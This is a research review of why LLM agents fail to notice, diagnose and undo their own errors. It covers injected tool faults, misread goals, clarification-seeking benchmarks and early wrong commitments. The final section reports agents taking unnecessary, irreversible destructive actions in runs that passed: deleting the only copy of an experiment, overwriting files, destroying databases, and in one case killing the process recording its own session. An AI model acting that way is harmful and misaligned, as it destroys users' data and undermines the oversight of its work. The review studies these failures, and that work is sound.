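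The contrast probably exaggerates the value of responding, because successful runs also tend to have errors that are easier to repair. An error message about a missing package makes the fix obvious, so almost any agent will install the package and carry on, and the run ends up among the successes. The counting rule may also widen the gap. A response in a failed run counts only if it comes before lock-in, but every response in a successful run counts, because there is no lock-in. If the 72% includes signals that arrived after lock-in, some agents in failed runs had no signal to respond to in time.

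In 24% of the failed runs, the agent noticed a problem but misdiagnosed it, and spent most of its steps after lock-in trying to repair the wrong cause. These attempts lasted a median of 21 steps. An agent that knows something is wrong still has to find the cause, and the visible message may point to a symptom instead.

Recovery also depends on where the error message appears. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) gave open models the same error text in different parts of the conversation. After a temporary fault such as a dropped connection, the right action in their tests was to repeat the call. When the error stayed inside the tool's output, five of six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. When a note restated the error next to the user's request, the same five models almost always acted correctly.

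The note also replaced the record of the failed call, so the improvement is not due to position alone. Removing the failed call also made Llama-3.3-70B worse at stopping after a permanent error. It stopped only 2% of the time, compared with 95% when the error stayed in the tool's output. When the researchers kept the failed call and put the note in a new user message, the model stopped every time.

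A model may not recognise an error even when the error message is in the record. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes an agent system in which a logging bug saved an HTTP 400 error page where the model expected industry news. The model wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had not happened, and the system sent it to the user as a routine digest. A person reading the saved page would have immediately recognised the error.

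Duan and colleagues report that agents in ReInBench recognized errors quickly, but their timings leave out the 678 errors that agents never repaired. The timings therefore can't show whether agents missed those errors or noticed them at once and couldn't fix them.

### Software and terminal runs

Rahman and colleagues report that software agents overlook 76% of their first mistakes but still solve the task in 72% of those runs, while terminal agents usually notice their first mistake but solve the task only 19% of the time. The overall figure of 38.5% unnoticed mistakes combines these very different rates. If it covers every run with a first mistake, about 27% of first mistakes go unnoticed in terminal and science runs together.

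They attribute this to feedback. A software project's tests catch errors that the agent's reasoning misses. A terminal task often has no such check, so an agent that notices a problem can't confirm that it has fixed it.

The domains differ in other ways, however. Terminal tasks are harder even in runs without a marked mistake, as the earlier comparison showed. Mistakes also come earlier in terminal tasks. Among the Traverse runs that contain a mistake, the median first one is at step 7 in terminal tasks and step 14 in software tasks, although the median run is about the same length (24 and 23 steps). When a mistake comes earlier, the agent has more time to either repair it or build on it.

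The feedback explanation also has a problem, because the judges counted an agent as noticing its mistake even when it was only reacting to an error message. If failing tests had prompted most of the repairs in software runs, the judges should have recorded many more of those mistakes as noticed. Many of the marked mistakes may instead have done little harm.

Comparing runs within each domain removes some of these differences. In software runs, agents solved 76% of tasks whether or not they noticed the mistake. In terminal runs, they solved 18% when they noticed it and 16% when they didn't. Rahman and colleagues conclude that noticing a mistake does not help an agent recover. The 76% software rate is above the overall 72%, however, so this comparison must leave out some runs, perhaps those whose scaffold records no reasoning.

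That conclusion is too strong, because agents notice some kinds of mistake more easily than others. A mistake that breaks the build produces error messages, while a slightly inefficient function produces none. If noticing a mistake raised an agent's chance of success by 20 points, but the noticed mistakes lowered that chance by 20 points more than the unnoticed ones did, runs with noticed and unnoticed mistakes would have equal success rates. Only an experiment can keep the mistake the same and change whether the agent sees it.

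### Experiments with injected faults

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tampers with an agent's tools to control what goes wrong. Its test set, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks in which an agent chains simulated tools, for example to look up a price and convert it into another currency. Some faults return an explicit error such as "404", and others return a well-formed but wrong answer, such as a negative stock count. Either kind can affect only the first call to the tool or last for the whole run. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by two of the nine models. In the "warned" rows, the prompt alerts the agent to possible tool failures.

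| Model and prompt | No fault | Explicit error, first call | Explicit error, every call | Wrong answer, first call | Wrong answer, every call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 49.0 | 27.0 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned | 76.3 | 75.5 | 39.5 | 27.8 | 25.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3 | 59.8 | 30.0 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned | 68.8 | 65.3 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 34.0 |

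Both models did much worse when an explicit error lasted, but whether a wrong answer lasted made almost no difference, presumably because an agent that trusts the answer never calls the tool again. A general warning with no information about the particular fault raised Claude's success on first-call wrong answers from 5.8% to 27.8% and Gemini's from 6.8% to 43.3%, so some of the wrong answers were already detectable without it.

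ToolMaze doesn't vary severity. A lasting fault is harder to work around than a temporary one, but using the wrong answer ruins the task in either case. An explicit error reveals the fault, but it also leaves the agent without a value and forces it to do something else. When a lasting fault leaves no other route, the agent passes by stopping gracefully, without completing the task.

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, found a different pattern after injecting one fault per run into 24 multi-step tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 models with and without extended reasoning. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs when the tool returned an explicit error, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs with no injected fault, partly because the simulated tools produce errors of their own.

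The faults that agents noticed less often were not the most damaging. Kraishan counted a run as recovered if it ended in the same state as the same model's fault-free run. Two fault-free runs of the same task matched 63.3% of the time. Only a missing tool, which the agents were told about, clearly lowered the rate, to 39.9%. Wrong values had no clear effect. They changed what the agent read but not the underlying data, and later calls worked normally, so many were probably low-severity errors that no later step depended on. In ToolMaze, by contrast, the fault always hit a tool that the agent needed for its chosen route.

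Kraishan also found that reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary versions and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but recovery did not differ significantly. Adding a prompt line that asked the agent to check each result did not change how often it noticed a fault, though he tested this only on the two Claude models.

The most direct test of visibility is *Outcome Monitors* (2026), in which four DeepSeek and Qwen models each attempted 80 ToolMaze tasks twice, once with a fault hidden and once with an advisory note attached to the faulty result. Woo and colleagues report that the note raised success from 10.9% to 28.1%. Visibility therefore matters, but agents still failed more than 70% of the tasks with the note. The effect of visibility alone is probably smaller than the 17-point gain, because the note also listed tools the agent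 could use to recover.

No published experiment appears to vary detectability and severity independently while keeping the difficulty of repair the same. Such an experiment could start from a point in a successful run where the agent has just written a settings file for a web server. The researcher would change one character in the file, either in the port number that the outcome test connects to or in a colour that the test ignores. A single edit would repair either error. To confirm how severe each error is, the researcher would have a script finish the task correctly without touching the error, then run the outcome test to see whether it fails.

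Each version then needs two forms, one in which the agent sees nothing unusual and one in which the tool's output identifies the wrong line without suggesting a fix. The researcher restarts the agent from each of the four combinations and records whether it repairs the error and whether it solves the task. About 42 restarts per combination would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the repair rate from 30% to 60%. The total is 168 restarts for each starting point, about half as many as Shen and colleagues used for each failed run.

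If agents leave errors alone mainly because they can't see them, the message should raise the repair rate for both the port number and the colour. If it raises the rate only for the port number, agents are ignoring errors they judge harmless, and a low overall repair rate would be less worrying than it looks. If the port number stays wrong even after the message, the problem is how the agent responds to what it reads. Repeating the test with an error that takes twenty steps to undo would show how much the effort of repair matters.

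## Why do agents carry a misread goal through to the end?

A misread goal is an error about what the user asked for rather than how to do it. An agent that mistypes a folder's name has the right goal but takes the wrong action, while one that misunderstands which folder the user meant may tidy the wrong one without ever issuing a bad command. These errors are often hidden and severe, although many would take only a step or two to fix if the agent noticed them.

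*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a prompt that has the agent rate, at each step, its confidence in its next action and, separately, its doubt about the request. The doubt is 0 if the request allows exactly one correct solution, 0.5 if it leaves open a choice on which the user probably has an unstated preference, and 1 if critical details are missing. Once the doubt reaches a set threshold, the agent has to ask the user.

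### The forms a misreading takes

Agents sometimes ignore or forget a requirement stated in the request. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) told Qwen 3 Coder that asking questions about unclear problem reports was critical to its success. It asked none, even when the report left out most of the details. Rereading the request would catch an error like this.

Rereading does not help when the request is ambiguous and the agent guesses what it means without asking. In an example from *ClarEval* (2026), the user wants code to "organize" a list. GPT-5 Coder asked whether this meant sorting and in which order, while CodeLlama-70B sorted the list by ID in ascending order. Requests can also contradict themselves. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, include a database question about schools in northern California that names schools in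 the south.

An agent can also attach a phrase to the wrong object. *EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that shop, save videos and bookmark places on simulated websites for a person wearing a camera. In one run, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was looking for a mixing bowl when the wearer added that the item should have a glass body. The agent switched to kettles without asking which object the wearer meant, and finished with a kettle in the cart.

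The request may also change while the agent is working. In another run, GPT-6.1 Terra saved a repainting tutorial at step 4. At step 6, the wearer asked for one that also covered surface preparation. The agent saved a suitable tutorial at step 11 but left the first one in the playlist, so the run failed. It stopped at step 12 of 20, with enough steps left to remove the first tutorial.

### Why the agent's own checks pass

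In one EgoUseBench task, the agent must shop for a spare preparation tool and the next two ingredients that the camera wearer adds to a salad. The video shows more than one tool. Gemini 3.8 Flash asked which one the wearer meant, learned that it was the scale behind the cutting board, and added a scale to the cart. DeepSeek added a cutting board without asking. Both agents then chose suitable ingredients.

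Adding a cutting board to a cart works just as well as adding a scale, so the website had no reason to return an error. If DeepSeek had checked the cart before finishing, it would have found a preparation tool and two ingredients, as it intended. Let $R$ be what the user wants, $\hat{R}$ the agent's reading of it, and $x$ the final state of the website. The run ends with

$x \models \hat{R} \quad \text{but} \quad x \not\models R$

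which means that the final state satisfies the agent's reading and not the user's request. The agent can only check the first part. More checking helps it find slips in carrying out $\hat{R}$, and each correction brings $x$ closer to the wrong target.

Coding agents run into the same problem with tests they write themselves. Vijayvargiya and colleagues instructed their agents to write a script that reproduces the reported error, edit the code, and rerun the script to confirm the fix. If the agent misunderstands which behaviour the user wants fixed, its script tests for the wrong behaviour and passes after the wrong fix. A hidden test based on the original report then fails, but the agent never sees it.

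An agent can fill some gaps in a request by exploring its environment. Vijayvargiya and colleagues distinguish details about where to make a change, which an agent can work out from the code, from details about what the user expects, which often only the user knows. An outside monitor can do better than the agent only if it has the user's actual requirements.

Misread goals are also hard to locate with the methods described earlier. Restarts can't detect a misreading that the agent always makes. If the agent instead chooses between two readings at random, its prefix value falls at the step where it settles on one, and that step may contain only reasoning. Annotators who apply Rahman and colleagues' rule might not mark that step, because the guess was reasonable. This may explain some of the failed Traverse runs that have no marked mistake.

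### Agents that can ask and agents that cannot

Vijayvargiya and colleagues measured how much asking questions helps agents on the 500 problem reports in SWE-bench Verified. They had GPT-4o rewrite each report as a summary meant to be too vague for an agent to solve the problem. The agents worked from the full report, from the summary alone, or from the summary with a simulated user who had the full report. In the third condition, the prompt required the agents to ask the user questions.

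Asking questions improved the results of all six models, by up to 74% relative to the summary alone. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on full reports, DeepSeek-v2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. Real users would probably gain less, since their vague reports tend to keep code snippets and error messages that the summaries removed. The simulated user also knew which files needed changing, information that isn't necessarily in the full reports.

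The agents did much worse when they had to decide for themselves whether to ask. In a second experiment, they received either a full report or a summary and could ask questions if anything was unclear. Claude Sonnet 4 asked nothing about 44% of the summaries, Claude Sonnet 3.5 about 81%, and Claude Haiku 3.5 about 97%. With a more insistent prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 asked nothing about 18% of the summaries and asked needlessly about only 3% of the full reports, while Llama 3.1 70B asked about 93% of the full reports. The experiment counted only questions asked in the first three turns.

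Trinh and colleagues ran a similar test on newer models, with 300 database and software tasks. Human annotators planted three to five gaps in each task, and a tool supplied the missing detail whenever the agent asked about a gap. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts. "Gaps found" is the share of gaps the model asked about.

| Model | Database: full request | Database: must ask | Gaps found | Software: full request | Software: must ask | Gaps found |
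|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 67.3 | 2.0 | 23.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 |

The design partly explains the drop. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that reference models solved at most 5% of the time without asking, and an agent has to fill every gap to pass. If Claude Opus 4.6 finds each database gap with an independent probability of 61%, it finds all of them (3.8 on average) in about 15% of attempts. It would then succeed at least once in three attempts about 40% of the time, which is almost exactly its measured score. With one gap per task, the same skill at asking would produce a much higher score.

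*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed only one or two pieces of information from each request. On MCP-Atlas, a set of tasks that use real online tools, giving agents a tool for asking questions raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate from 44.7% to 76.3% when one piece was missing. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 44.7% to 68.4%, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 60.5% to 73.7%. *LHAW* also found that vague wording can do more harm than a deletion. If a request mentions "the file", an agent may confidently choose one, whereas it may notice that a file is missing if the request doesn't mention one.

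In *SWE-Clar* (2026), nine frontier models attempted freelance software jobs from Upwork, starting from incomplete requests. Asking questions improved their work, but not to the level they reached with complete requirements.

### When the answer still helps

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, sought to separate the value of an answer from an agent's skill at asking. They prevented the agents from asking questions and supplied the missing information themselves at fixed points in the run, set as percentages of the number of actions the same model needs when the request is complete. The table shows the average chance of at least one success in three attempts when the missing information concerned the goal (what the agent should deliver). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash attempted all three test sets, and DeepSeek V3.2 attempted only MCP-Atlas.

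| Test set | Full request | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (code repair) | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| TheAgentCompany (office work) | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about the goal loses nearly all its value after the first 10% of a run. Only the MCP-Atlas results support this, and they cover 18 combinations of task and model. MCP-Atlas tasks take 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% point is the first or second action. On SWE-Bench Pro, an answer at the 90% point still raised success from 0.46 to 0.71, perhaps because an agent can rewrite code it has already edited. The SWE-Bench Pro curve may look flatter than it should, since some tasks take only one action and all five points then coincide.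 Success on TheAgentCompany was too low for timing to show an effect.

In a separate test on TheAgentCompany, agents could ask questions at any point. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, with its first question coming 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, with its first question coming 50% of the way through on average. Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

Asking questions at the start would not prevent every misreading, because an agent may not notice some ambiguities until it begins work. In HiL-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the planted gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it could read just the request. An agent can often ask what it should deliver before it starts, but it may not know that two columns could both be the "overall" rating until it has opened the table.

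### References and changing requests in EgoUseBench

In the experiments so far, the agent could ask for the missing information in words. Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when the information is in what the user sees. They gave six models the same 200 tasks in three versions. On average, the models solved 86.1% of the tasks when the final requirements were written out, 64.2% when they received the whole first-person video in advance, and 63.4% when video and messages arrived during the run.

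The last two figures are close, so changes arriving midway explain little of the loss. Most of it comes from having to work out what the request refers to. A language model, with some help from a human reviewer, labelled 82 failures from runs in which four of the models had the requirements in writing, and none was a misread goal. In live runs, misread goals made up 118 of the 321 labelled failures (37%) across all six models. Part of this difference follows from the setup, because a request that names the item leaves no reference to work out.

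Agents reached the new goal in 107 of 149 live runs where an update arrived when the website already satisfied the original request but not the new one. Changes were harder to handle if the wearer sent them after the agent had finished. On 98 such tasks, DeepSeek solved 73.5% when the change came during its work and 53.1% when it came afterwards. With late changes, it often found the right new item but left the old one in place, though it also had fewer steps left by then.

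Agents rarely asked about an unclear reference. In 28 tasks, the request could mean more than one object, and the six models asked a question in only three of their 168 live runs. In one task, the wearer wants the candy right next to a blue bag of Airheads, but there is a different candy on each side of the bag. Terra asked which side and bought the correct candy. Gemini, Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro and DeepSeek bought the same candy without asking and also passed.

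Chen and colleagues reviewed all 78 successful live runs by these four models on the 28 tasks, and judged that in 69 of them the agent chose an object while it was still unclear which one the request meant. Not all of these were lucky guesses. Terra passed 23 of the 28 tasks and asked only once, and flipping a coin between two candidates on each task would do that well less than one time in a thousand. DeepSeek passed 14, the number expected from coin flips. Either some requests were clearer than the reviewers thought, or Terra shares people's habits about which object a phrase usually means.

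### The agent's fault, the request's fault, and the price of a question

An agent is at fault if it overlooks a stated requirement. It is also at fault if it could have asked for clarification but silently picked one of several plausible readings with very different results. If it has no one to ask, the best it can do is choose the most likely reading and state the assumption, but outcome tests usually give no credit for that.

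Some failures come from the test. Pu and colleagues note that shortening "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" to "Find me all users" produces a different, perfectly valid task. An agent that returns every user has followed the request but fails the original check. They filtered out such cases, which made up 18 of the 233 shortened requests they generated from TheAgentCompany. Whether the repainting run failed is also debatable, because a user might not mind having two tutorials in a playlist. Tests can also be too lenient. Trinh and colleagues argue that an ordinary benchmark gives a lucky guess the same score as a careful question, so developers who select models by those scores have little reason to train them to ask.

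Every question also costs the user something. Pu and colleagues list the interruption, the delay while the agent waits, and the loss of trust when it asks too much. If a guess is right with probability $g$, a wrong result costs the user $W$ minutes, and a question costs $c$ minutes, asking pays when

$(1-g)\,W > c$

If two readings are equally likely and a wrong guess would lose 20 minutes, guessing loses ten minutes on average, so a two-minute question is worthwhile. If the agent's guess is 95% likely to be right ($g = 0.95$), the expected loss is one minute and the agent should go ahead without asking. The loss $W$ from a wrong guess is much larger if the agent is about to send a payment or delete data. Asking only helps if the user knows the answer, and some of the questions DeepSeek-v2 asked in Ambig-SWE were too technical for the person reporting the problem.

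Trinh and colleagues score an agent's questions by combining the share that address a real gap with the share of gaps the agent finds. An agent that asks fifty questions and finds four of five gaps scores only 14.5%. On software tasks, about three-quarters of Claude Opus 4.6's questions addressed none of the planted gaps, although a real user might have found some of those questions useful. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that coding agents may also ask about things the requirements already state. The Claude Sonnet models in Ambig-SWE avoided some unnecessary questions by exploring the code first. Claude Sonnet 4 asked roughly four questions per task and learned nearly as much as Qwen 3 Coder with six.

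Training can improve these habits. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B with a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward for the share of gaps found. The model then asked better questions and solved more held-out tasks. Training on database tasks alone also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, but each test used only 30 tasks.

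## Why are early wrong commitments hard to undo?

An agent that settles on the wrong reading of a request can do competent work towards the wrong goal. It can also understand the goal but adopt a wrong belief about the task, such as which file contains a bug. Later steps build on the early choice, and in many failed runs the agent never reverses it, even though most of the steps were still ahead when it made that choice. The model may keep following what it has already written, the workspace may fill with work that depends on the mistake, or the agent may have too few steps left to start again.

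### When runs are lost

Zhao and colleagues annotated 1,184 failed terminal runs. The median run lasted 27 steps, and the median decisive error came at step 7. Lock-in came a median of one step after the decisive error, and at the same step in 39% of runs. But the gap was three or more steps in 43.9% of runs, and more than ten steps in 239 runs.

The definitions explain part of this. Annotators date the decisive error to the start of the chain that led to failure. If a run contains three errors, each enough to make it fail and each equally likely to occur at any step, the earliest falls on average a quarter of the way through the run. The short gap between the error and lock-in is also weak evidence of how hard the error was to correct, because an agent that never re-examines its mistake locks in at once, however easy the correction would have been.

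Shen and colleagues used restarts to measure the loss directly. In the 47 failed runs of Qwen3.6-27B, the largest drop in the prefix value came at a median of 28% of the way through the run, and the point of no return came a median of six steps later. In 35 of the 47 runs (74%), the largest drop came at or before the agent's first edit to the repository. A step chosen at random would fall that early only about 46% of the time, because the first edit came 46% of the way through on average. For the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the largest drop came at a median of 27% of the way through.

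The step with the largest drop usually looks ordinary. It was a read in 81% of cases and an edit in only 6%. But 75% of all steps are reads, so reading is hardly riskier than anything else the agent does. Shen and colleagues suggest that the damage comes from how the agent interprets what it has read.

Some runs are lost late. In one Django run, the fitted value did not fall until step 50 of 58, 26 steps after the first edit. In nine of the 60 Qwen3.5-9B runs, the largest drop came at the last step, when the agent submitted its work or ran out of steps while it still had a chance of succeeding.

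### A file search in matplotlib

The matplotlib run mentioned earlier shows that an agent can lose its chance of success at a step where it does very little. The task was to fix the spacing between subfigures, which are panels inside a larger figure. Qwen3.6-27B confirmed the bug and read the code of the `SubFigure` class at step 5. At step 6 it reasoned that a different class, `GridSpec`, must handle the spacing, and searched the files for it. The pass rate fell from 9 of 32 restarts before the search to none of 32 after it, which puts its chance of success by then below about 8%.

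Three of the four judges placed the mistake at step 17, where the agent first stated its wrong diagnosis in full. Nothing had visibly gone wrong yet. The agent did not edit the repository until step 23, and the first error message after that edit came at step 31.

The agent had changed no files and had 94 of its 100 steps left, so neither a cluttered workspace nor a short budget can explain the drop. The code of `SubFigure` was still in the context. The only additions were the agent's reasoning about `GridSpec` and a list of files. Restarts alone can't show which of these caused the drop. To find out, a researcher could delete the reasoning, keep the list of files and restart the agent another 32 times.

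The agent's position at step 5 was also unusually good for this task, which it had passed in only two of its first eight attempts and none of 24 later ones. The first five steps had apparently brought it to the right part of the code, and at step 6 its odds fell back to their usual low level. In eight fresh attempts with 94 steps each, it passed once. This model may therefore tend to reach the wrong idea about `GridSpec` anyway.

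### The model's own earlier text

The scikit-learn run described earlier is better evidence that the record of earlier steps can hold an agent back. The agent lost that run at step 19, before editing any file. Shen and colleagues gave it eight fresh attempts at the task, each with the 81 steps the original run had left, and seven passed. The model, the task and the number of steps were the same, so the main difference was the 19 steps of earlier text.

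Researchers have studied this effect more systematically in conversations than in agent runs. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions into pieces, which a simulated user revealed over several turns. For example, the user first asks how long someone will take to get ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions how fast he makes snowballs, how many he needs and how quickly they melt. The tasks included writing code and database queries, solving maths problems and summarising documents. Fifteen models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did 39% worse on average than when they received the whole instruction at once. When all the pieces came in one message, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the splitting had lost little information.

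Laban and colleagues also tried repeating the user's information. The table shows average scores out of 100 on four of the tasks.

| What the model receives | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, then a final message with all of them | 66.5 | 76.6 |
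| One piece per turn, with the earlier pieces repeated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |

In both the second and fourth rows, the model has the full request in a single message, but in the fourth row an earlier conversation precedes it. With that conversation, GPT-4o scores about 14 points lower and GPT-4o-mini about 18 points lower. GPT-4o failed 40.9% of the conversations before the final message, and it solved 43% of those after receiving the message. Starting from a single message, it would have solved at least 78% of those tasks, because it fails only 9.1% of all tasks in that condition.

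The model's own earlier answers may not explain the whole gap, because the conversation also contains the user's fragments. But Laban and colleagues found that models often proposed complete solutions too early, filled in missing details with assumptions, and then relied on those solutions when more information arrived. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did about as badly as the others. Their replies were 33% longer on average, which left room for more assumptions.

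*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) disputes this diagnosis. It argues that the models have not lost any ability but misunderstand what users mean, and it reports that a method aimed at this problem reduces the loss considerably. The two accounts overlap, because the early commitment that a model fails to abandon may itself be a misunderstanding. But if misunderstanding were the only problem, a complete restatement should fix it, and in the table a restatement recovers only about half of the loss. A model may still read the restatement in light of its first interpretation.

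*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026), a paper on repairing conversations, cites evidence that a system can sometimes drop all of a model's earlier replies without making the conversation worse. It also cites findings that models struggle to correct themselves without outside feedback but can often fix an error once someone tells them where it is. That would help explain why an agent doesn't undo a mistake that takes one step to reverse, such as choosing the wrong class in matplotlib. The agent first has to suspect that choice among all the others in its record.

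Early wrong commitments could be easier for agents to undo than for chat models, because a failing test can contradict a wrong idea, which a patient simulated user never does. But they could also be harder to undo, because an agent chooses what to look at. Once it suspects the wrong class, it will mostly open files about that class, and its record will fill with accurate information that has no bearing on the bug.

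We can't tell from finished runs how often agents repeat a failed approach because they are anchored to their earlier text. Zhao and colleagues found that in 15% of their failed runs, the agent spent most of its steps after lock-in repeating essentially the same approach, for a median of 17 further steps. Anchoring would explain this, but an agent that knew no other approach would do the same. Fresh attempts distinguish the two explanations, as they did on scikit-learn.

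### Work built on the mistake

An early mistake is harder to undo once an agent has built on it, for example by writing sixteen web pages in the wrong folder. In software repair, however, agents often lose the task before they have changed any code. In Shen and colleagues' step-by-step results, the certified point of no return came before the agent's first edit to the repository in 23 of the 47 runs. In two of those 23 it came at step 0, so the agent had little chance from the start. In the SymPy run described earlier, the task was lost by step 28, and the agent made its first edit at step 34.

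Accumulated work probably matters in some of the other 24 runs, but restarts from those runs can't isolate its effect, because an agent that has made several edits has also written several explanations of why they are right. To separate the effects of the edits and the explanations, a researcher could keep the record and reset the files, or keep the files and give the agent a clean record. The second version would also show whether a fresh agent accepts or questions the flawed code it finds.

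Work already on disk may be a bigger obstacle to undoing a wrong commitment in terminal tasks, where agents install packages, move data and start services. Even there, the amount of work is only part of the explanation. In the GPT-5 website run, Zhao and colleagues placed the lock-in at step 6, before the agent had written any pages.

### Fewer steps left

Running out of steps explains late losses better than early ones. In the 29 runs where the agent submitted its work, the largest drop came at a median of 24% of the way through, and only 6% of the restarts ran out of steps, so most failed restarts ended with the agent submitting a wrong fix with steps left. In the 18 runs that hit the 100-step limit, the largest drop came at a median of 44%, and 62% of the restarts ran out of steps.

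Shen and colleagues also restarted ten of the runs with the full 100 steps. In two of them, both on SymPy, the largest drop moved to step 100, so with enough steps the agent still had a chance almost until the original run ended. In the matplotlib run, it moved from step 6 to step 41. That shift seems to contradict the 32 failures after the file search, but this check used only eight restarts per point, so a single pass from step 40 could have caused it. Still, it suggests the agent can occasionally abandon its wrong idea if it has enough steps.

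### Why wrong steps come in clusters

If mistakes in the record lead to later mistakes, wrong steps should tend to follow other wrong steps. Rahman and colleagues found this pattern in the step labels they analysed.

| Runs | Next step wrong after a correct step | Next step wrong after a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Terminal | 5.3% | 58.1% |

Rahman and colleagues conclude that errors spread, because a step is roughly 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step. Some of this increase may come from how steps are labeled, since one mistake can span several steps, as when an agent writes a faulty command and then retries it with a small change. Suppose an agent's mistakes are independent, but two out of three take two steps and the rest take one. Two of every five wrong steps would then be followed by another wrong step, even though no mistake caused another.

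The percentages also imply that a series of wrong steps lasts only about 1.7 steps on average in software runs and 2.4 in terminal runs before the annotators mark a step as correct again. A wrong belief can last much longer, because an agent can follow it for twenty steps that each look sensible given the evidence it had. Clustering in the labels is therefore a poor measure of how long an agent stays committed to a mistake.

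Errors can also cluster because some runs are harder than others. Suppose errors within a run are independent, and the agent gets 2% of its steps wrong in nine runs out of ten and 30% wrong in the tenth. A wrong step then probably comes from a hard run, where the next step is also more likely to be wrong. Across all runs, the next step would be wrong 19.5% of the time after a wrong step and 4.1% of the time after a correct one.

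Difficulty alone probably can't explain the full effect. To reach 40% in this example, the agent would have to get about 44% of its steps wrong in the hard runs and almost none wrong in the rest. With 28 steps per run, the average for the software runs, annotators would then find a mistake in only about 20% of runs, but they marked one in 306 of the 600 software runs in Traverse (51%). Difficulty can still skew results from this kind of data. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 9,374 coding runs by Mehtiyev and Assunção in which the usual link between longer runs and failure reversed once the researchers controlled for task difficulty.

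Rahman and colleagues found that root faults fall from 58% of mistakes in the first third of a run to 39% in the last, while the share of cascade errors rises. This is a further sign that errors spread, but the share of root faults would tend to fall even if the agent were no more likely to build on a mistake late in the run than early on, because the first mistake in any run is a root fault by definition and a cascade error can only follow an earlier error.

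Researchers could measure how errors spread by restarting a run many times from just before a wrong step. They would compare the continuations that repeat the wrong step with those that don't. Both groups would have the same task, earlier record and remaining budget. If later steps were wrong much more often in the continuations that repeated the mistake, even after the agent had finished carrying it out, the error would be causing new ones.

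## What happens after irreversible actions and lost state?

Shen and colleagues could restart an agent from any step because they could rebuild its container. An operator whose agent has deleted a customer database may have nothing to rebuild it from. Restarts also measure only damage to the task. The prefix value falls if an agent deletes a file the task needs, but it may not change if the agent deletes something the user needs for another purpose. It can even rise if the deletion frees disk space the agent needed.

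*AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) labels each error twice, once for the kind of mistake and once for its consequence. The consequences include a wrong final state, an unsafe side effect, a privacy leak and no impact at all. A delete command with the wrong folder name could have any of these consequences, but an outcome test usually detects only a wrong final state.

### Destructive actions in runs that pass

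In one run that Rahman and colleagues collected, an agent was building a software project when the terminal returned "No space left on device". The agent deleted the largest directory it could find, finished the build and passed. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, so the deletion destroyed weeks of computation. Rahman and colleagues describe every step as locally reasonable. Freeing space was reasonable, but the agent could have first checked what the directory contained.

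They also checked all their runs for unsafe actions, including the runs that passed. A keyword scan flagged possible cases, and a language model read the whole run to judge whether each action was unsafe, necessary and reversible, and whether the agent had acknowledged the risk. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, they found 65 unsafe actions in 2,518 runs, most of them by 2025 models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.

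| Property of the action | Share of the 65 |
|---|---|
| Unnecessary for the task | 100% |
| Agent acknowledged no risk | 97% |
| A keyword search would miss it | 77% |
| Irreversible | 75% |
| Annotators had labelled the step correct | 54% |

The most common types were file overwrites (19), data deletions (17) and database destructions (13). In one case the agent killed the process that was recording its own session, and the run still passed.

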